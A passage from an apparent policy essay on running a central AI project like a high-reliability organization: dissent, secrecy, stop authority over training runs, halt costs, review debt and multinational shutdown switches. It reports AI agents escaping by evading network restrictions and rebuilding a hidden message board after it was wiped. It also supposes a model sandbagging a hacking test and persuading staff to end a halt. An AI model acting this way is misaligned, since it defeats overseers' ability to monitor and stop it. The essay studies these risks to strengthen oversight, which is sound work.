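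Dissenters would also have fewer alternative employers. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives", had worked at OpenAI too. Under the international proposal, member countries would ban the largest training runs outside the project, so somebody in Coxon's position would have to leave this kind of work altogether. Researchers would therefore risk more by arguing with their managers. Outsiders able to judge who was right would also be harder to find because, as *Safety Features* acknowledges, the project might have hired most of the people who understand the technology.

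Secrecy would probably increase. A central project would keep its data centers off outside networks and its models away from foreign spies, for good reasons, but these measures would also keep out critics. American law protects government contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger", but it is hard to prove that an AI danger is specific before it has happened. *Safety Features* discusses a weaker test, a reasonable belief that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. Information can also get out through inspectors general. At the Defense Department they report to Congress twice a year, and the reports become public within 60 days, except for anything that would harm national security.

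The law could in principle replace the pressure that rivals used to supply, as it does for nuclear plants, where a regulator can shut a reactor down. Little of this exists for AI. Rosenbacke and colleagues could find no leading laboratory that had described which outsider can stop anything, and the outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit would be able to look and warn. (Three of the four work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in more review, but the observation is easy to check.)

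A regulator with real powers may still not use them. Switzerland's financial supervisor had broad authority over the bank Credit Suisse and had raised concerns for years, but it never took its strongest measure, and in 2023 the bank collapsed over a weekend. A regulator would find it even harder to shut down the country's only advanced AI developer, particularly if hospitals and the army used its models.

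### Whether research can be run like a flight deck

AI safety writers have been interested in HROs since at least 2018. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018) was mostly about users, and argued that in high-risk applications, the people and the AI system together must function as an HRO. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) drew positive lessons from HROs and expressed hope that someone might turn those lessons into quantitative principles for handing tasks to AI systems.

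An obvious objection is that checklists suit work people understand well enough to list its steps. Landing a jet is difficult, but the task is the same each day and the crew knows what success looks like. A developer training a new model is trying to make something that has never existed. *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies* suggests that designing new aircraft may be a closer parallel than flying them. It also raises a problem with deference to expertise, since the person who knows most about building a model may not be the one who thinks hardest about how it could go wrong.

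HRO research has been applied to work of this kind before. After the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared NASA with three organizations that manage high risk successfully, and judged that NASA lacked the characteristics that could have prevented the disaster. Boin and Schulman (2008) argued in *Assessing NASA's Safety Culture* that the board had misapplied the research, and that NASA's human spaceflight programs had never been HROs and could not have become them. If they are right, telling an AI developer to become an HRO may be equally unhelpful.

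I think the objection holds for research but not for much of an AI company's daily work. Staff restrict what agents can reach on the network, watch the monitoring systems, guard the files that contain the model and restart failed jobs. These are repeated tasks with known ways to fail, and the escape of OpenAI's agents began with a failure in one of them, when the agents got around network restrictions. Frontline checking should help with such tasks. It is less likely to show whether a new training method produces a deceptive model, because that requires experiments that other researchers repeat.

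*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) similarly recommends HRO practices but argues that AI developers must go beyond them, partly because most AI researchers do not understand how to reduce overall risk. A technique that improves one measure of safety may also make the model more capable, and so leave the danger as large as before, whereas a carrier crew that sets a cable correctly does not make the next landing more dangerous.

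A leader with plenty of time would still have to change how its people work. *Unsafe at any AUC* warns against treating a safety culture as a component to install. Culture affects which safety measures staff see as legitimate, but someone still has to carry them out. A chief executive could announce that anyone may halt a training run, and staff might still not believe it.

### A worrying result during a training run

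Suppose an engineer is watching a three-month training run. Halfway through, on a Friday evening, the newest version of the model does worse on a test of hacking skill than last week's version, although it has improved at everything else. The most likely explanation is a broken test. But the model may have learned to recognize the test and score low on purpose, in which case the developer can no longer trust the model's other test results. It will take several days to find out which explanation is right.

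Under a chain of approval, the engineer reports the result and the run continues. The table compares this with the procedure in *Safety Features*, which gives even junior technical staff the authority to halt a run. The times for the chain are invented, but delays of that length could occur even if nobody were lazy.

| Time since the result | Chain of approval | Stop authority |
|---|---|---|
| **Minutes** | The engineer writes to the team lead | A designated contact must carry out the engineer's halt |
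| **One hour** | The team lead asks for the test again | The compliance and risk teams have a written justification |
| **Several hours** | The test is running; everyone has gone home | If the threat looks credible, it goes to the board and a senior official |
| **Monday** | The head of training hears of it and wants more evidence | Staff are investigating with the run halted |
| **Wednesday** | A safety committee discusses whether to pause | The board hears the case for restarting, if nobody has resolved the matter sooner |

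Senior staff would take turns as the contact. During a turn, the project would keep them away from the model, in case it had become persuasive enough to talk them out of a halt. The contact has no power to refuse, so the engineer does not have to convince anyone on Friday evening.

A short halt should be cheap. Engineers can save a run and resume it later, so they lose machine time but little work. If the machines cost $2 million a day, an hour's halt costs about $83,000 and two weeks cost $28 million. At the earlier threshold, where the accident must cost about 97 times as much as the halt, the hour is worth allowing if it might prevent an accident costing at least $8 million, and the two weeks if the accident would cost at least $2.7 billion. Staff can also use the idle machines to investigate. In a close race, a halt does more harm by letting rivals gain ground than by idling the machines,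 and a commanding lead would remove most of that harm.

Deciding to restart is harder than deciding to halt. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI rebuilt the service its escaped agents had been using and wiped the message board they used to communicate. Within days of the tests resuming, the agents had built another board. A halt gives people time to find the cause, but they mostly waste that time if they restart without finding it.

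*Safety Features* would therefore require the technical team to convince a supermajority of the board that continuing is safe, unless lower levels settle the matter first. The proposal doesn't specify what happens if the first hour ends without a decision from a senior person. If the run then resumes automatically, a manager can end the engineer's halt by not responding. But if the run stays halted until a supermajority approves, one engineer and a minority of the board can hold up the whole project.

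A better default might be to keep the run halted for up to a day while a safety officer who does not answer to the head of training examines the evidence and signs a decision either way. Only disputed cases would go to the board. Companies' current rules are of little help when the engineer has only one odd number. *The Law of Stop* (2026) finds that OpenAI's framework requires a halt to development only at a "critical" capability.

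The board's standard could also lead to very long halts. *Safety Features* concedes that nobody can yet write a complete safety argument for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. A company with rivals two months behind would probably relax the standard rather than accept a year-long pause. A single leader could keep to the standard for longer, which may be the most valuable benefit of its lead.

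### Needless halts and deliberate obstruction

Stop authority makes an organization at least slightly less coherent. If 1,000 people may halt the run and each does so needlessly once in five years, there will be 200 needless halts a year. Halts of an hour each would idle the run for about eight days a year, and halts of a day each would idle it for more than half the year. This is another reason to require a second opinion before anyone extends a halt.

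People might also use halts to win arguments. A team that wants more computing time could find something alarming in another team's run. Employees who think the whole project should stop could take turns calling one-hour halts, each with a plausible reason. *Safety Features* recognizes the danger of sabotage, including by insiders working for someone else. It mentions a weaker alternative in which staff may only request a pause and the compliance or risk team must answer quickly. But it prefers the immediate halt for a project that wants to take the fewest risks, since a dangerous model might leave very little time. I think that is right for the first hour, after which *Safety Features* suggests that a senior person must agree.

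The Navy seems to have little trouble of this kind, but stable rank gives its sailors less to fight about. Factions would have far stronger motives to fight in a project that might decide who controls the most powerful technology. The leader would need a rule that nobody can halt a run twice on the same evidence, and a neutral person to apply it. As on a carrier, nobody should be penalized for an honest halt that turns out to be needless.

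A count of halts would be as ambiguous as a hospital's count of error reports. Rosenbacke and colleagues would prefer to count the decisions that changed after a challenge, before any halt was needed. This is a better measure, although a manager could inflate it by proposing reckless plans and then accepting corrections.

### Bad plans and bad aims

The engineer's odd result may point to a fault in operation, which HRO practice is designed to handle. If the problem were instead a schedule that allowed two weeks of testing for a model that needs ten, halting the run would not fix it.

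Plans need to be challenged in a different way. *Safety Features* recommends a procedure like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's for technical disagreements, in which a panel of three reviews an employee's objection. Ideally, the panel members know the subject and are outside the employee's chain of command. The employee can appeal, and in the AI version a representative could speak for anyone who wished to remain anonymous. The procedure is meant to resolve the disagreement, whereas many dissent channels only let leaders know that someone disagrees.

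Rosenbacke and colleagues add a way to spot an overambitious schedule. A developer would publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it, and would commit in advance to what the checkers must finish before the next big step. They call unfinished checking that carries over to the next model "review debt". A company can manipulate both times, and a slow review is not necessarily a good one, but a growing debt would be hard to explain away. A single leader could more easily take the time to clear it, but outsiders would have no other developer's figures to compare with the leader's.

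Most high-reliability practices can't correct a bad goal set by the leader. La Porte and Consolini's conditions begin with agreement on goals, and *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) likewise describes HROs as unifying their goals through central policy and culture. Frontline staff with stop authority could resist for a while if they disagreed with the goal and the leader still needed them. But the leader chooses whom to hire, can withdraw that authority, and may be able to replace reluctant engineers with AI agents.

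Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that the first project to build AGI becomes, in effect, a world government. Anyone who wants outsiders to be able to stop such a project has to arrange that before the project gains such power.

The international proposal tries to do so with nine founding countries. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, enough to carry ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of at least six founders. The list of major decisions does not include whether to continue a training run, though the project would have to follow a safety policy approved by two-thirds of the votes. The leaders of every founding country would also have access to switches that shut down the data centers.

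Those switches would give governments a power like the sailor's right to halt a landing. Forethought doubts that the United States would accept them, and mentions a substitute in which each founder owns some of the chips and may destroy its own if it thinks the others are breaking the agreement. Destroying chips is expensive and irreversible, so a government would be unlikely to do it over one strange test result. By the time it was sure the project had a bad aim, the chips might no longer matter.
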